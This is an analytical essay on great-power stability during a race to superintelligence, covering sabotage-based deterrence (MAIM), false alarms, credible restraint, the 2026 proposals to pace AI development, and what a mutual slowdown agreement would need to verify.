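Critics agree most about visibility. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* makes the related point that MAIM needs a level of progress that outsiders can monitor, and that stopping a project at that level has to prevent the advances that would have followed.

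The AI Frontiers article distinguishes two errors. A state may miss a breakthrough, or it may mistake ordinary activity for a bid for dominance, as Washington might if China bought chips for a national cloud service. Debs and Monteiro's model allows only the first error. If the second is added, mistaken attacks arise much more easily. For example, if one rival in ten is making such a bid, and intelligence services raise the alarm in 90 percent of real cases and 10 percent of the others, half of all alarms are false.

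In the running example, D attacks if it thinks the chance of a program is above 19 percent, so an alarm that is right half the time is enough to make it attack. If covert sabotage wasted 0.02 rather than the 0.06 a war would, D would act on a 6 percent chance. Less wasteful sabotage may prevent wars, but it also lets governments act on weak suspicion, and the target may not treat a mistaken act as minor.

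Hendrycks and Khoja reply that building superintelligence would bring these dangers with or without their proposal. They argue that poor visibility into rivals' programs would push frightened states toward early attacks, and that agreed stages of escalation and inspections would help. This is a fair defense of their recommendations, but it does not support their forecast that the threats will keep the peace, because the critics' objection is that states would be making those threats with poor information.

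#### Where is the line?

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state could say which step by its rival would justify sabotage. The leader could advance in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. The bargaining models suggest that this would work less well than it seems, because a state that foresees its whole decline considers the steps together, as in Krainin's work on slow shifts. Small steps protect the leader only if the follower cannot tell where they lead, which is quite possible with AI.

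Hendrycks and Khoja do propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. David Abecassis, another critic, objects that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years by most projections, and that states deter attacks on their power grids without saying exactly what would provoke retaliation.

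In Schram's model of hassling, a leader that is unsure what its rival will tolerate may hold back, though it may also be tempted to gamble. The models also confirm that speed is decisive, since the rival needs time to act at least once, but they don't show whether it will have that time.

#### Will the threat stay limited?

The follower also has to believe that it can sabotage a project without starting a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. If American officials expect this, they will treat China's threat of sabotage as a bluff, and China may then have to carry it out to be believed.

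*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. But if better defenses made covert sabotage impossible, deterrence would rest on the threat of open attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. In Schram's terms, losing this low-level option would return the states to a choice between war and acceptance.

This explains why the proposal oddly calls for each state to leave its most valuable projects somewhat exposed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise finds that a system of mutual threats is stable only if each side can monitor the other well enough and do enough damage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite, which is to make the AI industry resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. This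 would deter attacks without slowing American progress.

Finished protection does deter an attack in Debs and Monteiro's longer game, because attacking would gain D too little time. Before the protection is finished, a state about to lose its ability to strike has a reason to attack if it expects the rival's weapon soon. Building defenses quickly, or before AGI looks close, would shorten or avoid this dangerous period. Both camps could accept this, although Hendrycks and his colleagues would still object to the result.

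MAIM is meant to lower the chance that a bid for superintelligence succeeds. The models predict that this keeps the peace if the chance falls low enough for the rival to tolerate and a state that tries and fails loses more than it would have by stopping. The second condition is harder to meet for commercial AI.

### A promise not to abuse the lead

The leader could try to make its lead less frightening instead of slowing its rivals. Patell and Guest call this restraint. The United States would commit not to threaten its rivals' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states cannot trust such assurances and that Russia, for one, would not be reassured by them. Patell and Guest reply that Hendrycks and Khoja never considered whether the United States could deliberately build that trust.

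Patell and Guest treat this as a commitment problem. In their model, the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The leader makes a public commitment, and the rival then attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains the power to dominate and decides whether to use it.

Whether the leader's commitment is credible depends on the kind of loss it accepts. If it takes a loss at the start, whatever it does later, the rival learns nothing, because an aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an attack and would accept the same loss and wait. A penalty that the leader suffers only if it breaks its word can work, but it has to be at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination. A damaged reputation is unlikely to be that large a penalty for a state that no longer needs other states.

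Even a sincere leader may change or be replaced. In their model the rival holds back only if

**chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive ≤ rival's loss from war / rival's loss from domination.**

If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the rival will tolerate up to a 10 percent chance of it rather than attack. That threshold is low, but the rival may also doubt that AI can bring such dominance, or that the United States will achieve it. Suppose it gives each of these an even chance. The chance of domination then stays within 10 percent as long as the rival puts the chance that the United States would abuse its power at no more than 40 percent. If the United States lowered that estimate from 60 percent to 40, it would prevent an attack without having to prove that it could be trusted. Patell and Guest rest much of their case on this kind of doubt, which seems to be the strongest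 part.

Their promise covers a rival's survival, whereas in the nuclear models D fights over its share of everything the two states dispute. The table shows what R would have to promise in three cases, assuming it also gives D the whole benefit today.

| Case | Share R must leave D afterwards | What R would gain in total by breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, permanent shift | 0.83 | 2.7 |
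| Running example, lead of three periods | 0.63 until D catches up | 0.18 |
| Two evenly matched nuclear powers, where AGI lets R win any war at no cost | 0.11 | 1.1 |

In the first case a promise about survival would do little, since D would fight unless it kept most of what it has. War between nuclear powers is so destructive that a modest guarantee is enough, and a promise not to threaten the rival's survival might roughly provide it. The second row supports another of Patell and Guest's arguments, that assurances need to last only until the balance recovers. In that row, R's temptation is about a fifteenth of what it is when the shift is permanent.

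In every case R still has something to gain by breaking its word, so its promise is not enough unless something removes that gain. Some of the measures Patell and Guest propose are ordinary. AI developers could write respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could tighten its control over first strikes and covert action. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered only operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might not meet either condition.

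Other measures are openly speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country that would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that physically cannot strike first, or systems that would shut down its own key assets if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a mechanism loosely similar to the last idea, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

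Measures like these come close to Chadefaux's bargaining over power. Their weakness is that AI may change the value of anything R puts at stake. A sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed, and a dominant state might simply take the chips back. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had such an advantage, but adds that even a dominant state might find that subduing China was not worth it.

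In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also prefers restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war, but wants the restraint to be mutual. In the models, mutual restraint has a clear advantage because a rival with obligations of its own is less able to exploit the leader's restraint.

Restraint therefore raises the share that D can expect after the shift. The models predict that this reduces the danger of an attack, provided that R would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise. However, Patell and Guest warn that announcing new rules for AI-derived weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close, giving it a reason to attack sooner.

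### Slowing down together

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and set out proposals for US law at the end of November.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of those who build and govern it. Amodei's plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Its new element is a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying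 the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei does not support a general pause.

Terry (2026) wrote in a *National Review* post, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that the proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to the September essay by arguing that Amodei was right about the commercial race but should not be the one to regulate it, because Anthropic was winning and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, which is a stronger argument against voluntary waiting periods than against a law.

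China poses the most important difficulty for the bargaining models. Parekh writes in a second newsletter that it underlies the debate, with Amodei and Huang disagreeing about both Chinese access to chips and open-source AI. Amodei had earlier argued that authoritarian countries would continue if democracies slowed down, because nobody could enforce a halt. An American waiting period alone does not resolve that concern.

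#### What a one-sided delay would do

Suppose that China is six months behind and does not observe waiting periods, while each American waiting period delays the next American model by its full length. Periods of 90 days would erase the American lead after two generations of models, and periods of 14 days would erase it after thirteen. Real delays would probably be smaller, since engineers can do other work while they wait.

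While the United States stayed ahead, a shorter lead would give China less reason to attack. If China overtook it for good, the United States would be the one expecting to decline. In the example of two evenly matched states, it would then attack if war cost each side less than 0.16 per period, the same threshold that applies to China when China expects to decline. A one-sided delay by the United States therefore reduces the incentive to attack only until China takes the lead. This gives Amodei a reason to combine pacing at home with limits on chips for China, though the limits would revive China's fear of a long American lead.

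#### What an agreement would have to verify

If both states slowed down, neither would have to give up its position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and looks for the costs at which pausing is in a state's own interest. It cites Katzke and Futerman's argument that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each state prefers to hold back if the other does.

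The distinction affects how much verification a pact needs. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, a state gains by racing alone when the shared harm is 1. A state that keeps the agreement gets 7. One that accelerates in secret gets 7.5 if its rival doesn't notice and 6 if the rival notices in time to accelerate too. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the rival notices in time at least a third of the time. If the prize for coming first doubles from 10 to 20, the required detection rate rises to 75 percent, so a pact that works while AI looks useful may fail when it looks decisive.

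When the shared harm is 2, neither state gains by cheating on a pact that the other keeps, so the pact does not need a way to catch cheats. But each state does better to accelerate unless it is at least 75 percent sure that the other will hold back. Inspections would then be for reassuring both sides, which is as much a political task as a technical one.

In either case, the inspectors would need to establish that the systems a state has declared are what it says they are, and that it has no powerful systems it has not declared. Patell and Guest describe both requirements in their discussion of restraint. The second might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centers. Mechanisms built into chips could help, but may take several years to develop. If export controls lead China to make more of its own chips, counting them could also become harder, since inspectors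 could no longer rely on the records of a few foreign suppliers.

A waiting period is harder to verify than a limit on the size of data centers. Inspectors would have to find out within the 60 to 90 days whether a laboratory was using a finished model to improve the next one, in the same buildings and on the same chips as its other work. As the AI Frontiers article notes, the observation needed to monitor a rival's progress would also help to steal its secrets. Coe and Vaynman found a similar problem in military inspections.

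Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would supply one. Delaney agrees that both sides would want verification under such threats, since each would otherwise feel pressure to break out first. This is consistent with the models, because in Bas and Coe's theory a deal over an advanced program works only if the other state could credibly attack. But the same threats give each side a reason to hide what it has, and the models do not show which effect would be stronger.

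Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, make a proposal that would require less inspection. A cartel of leading states and companies would mark military AI systems, for example with watermarks or distinct hardware, so outsiders could tell them from civilian ones. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The marks could show a rival which systems were military, but not whether a civilian laboratory had begun letting its models build their successors, the step that Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow and that Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as grounds for sabotage.
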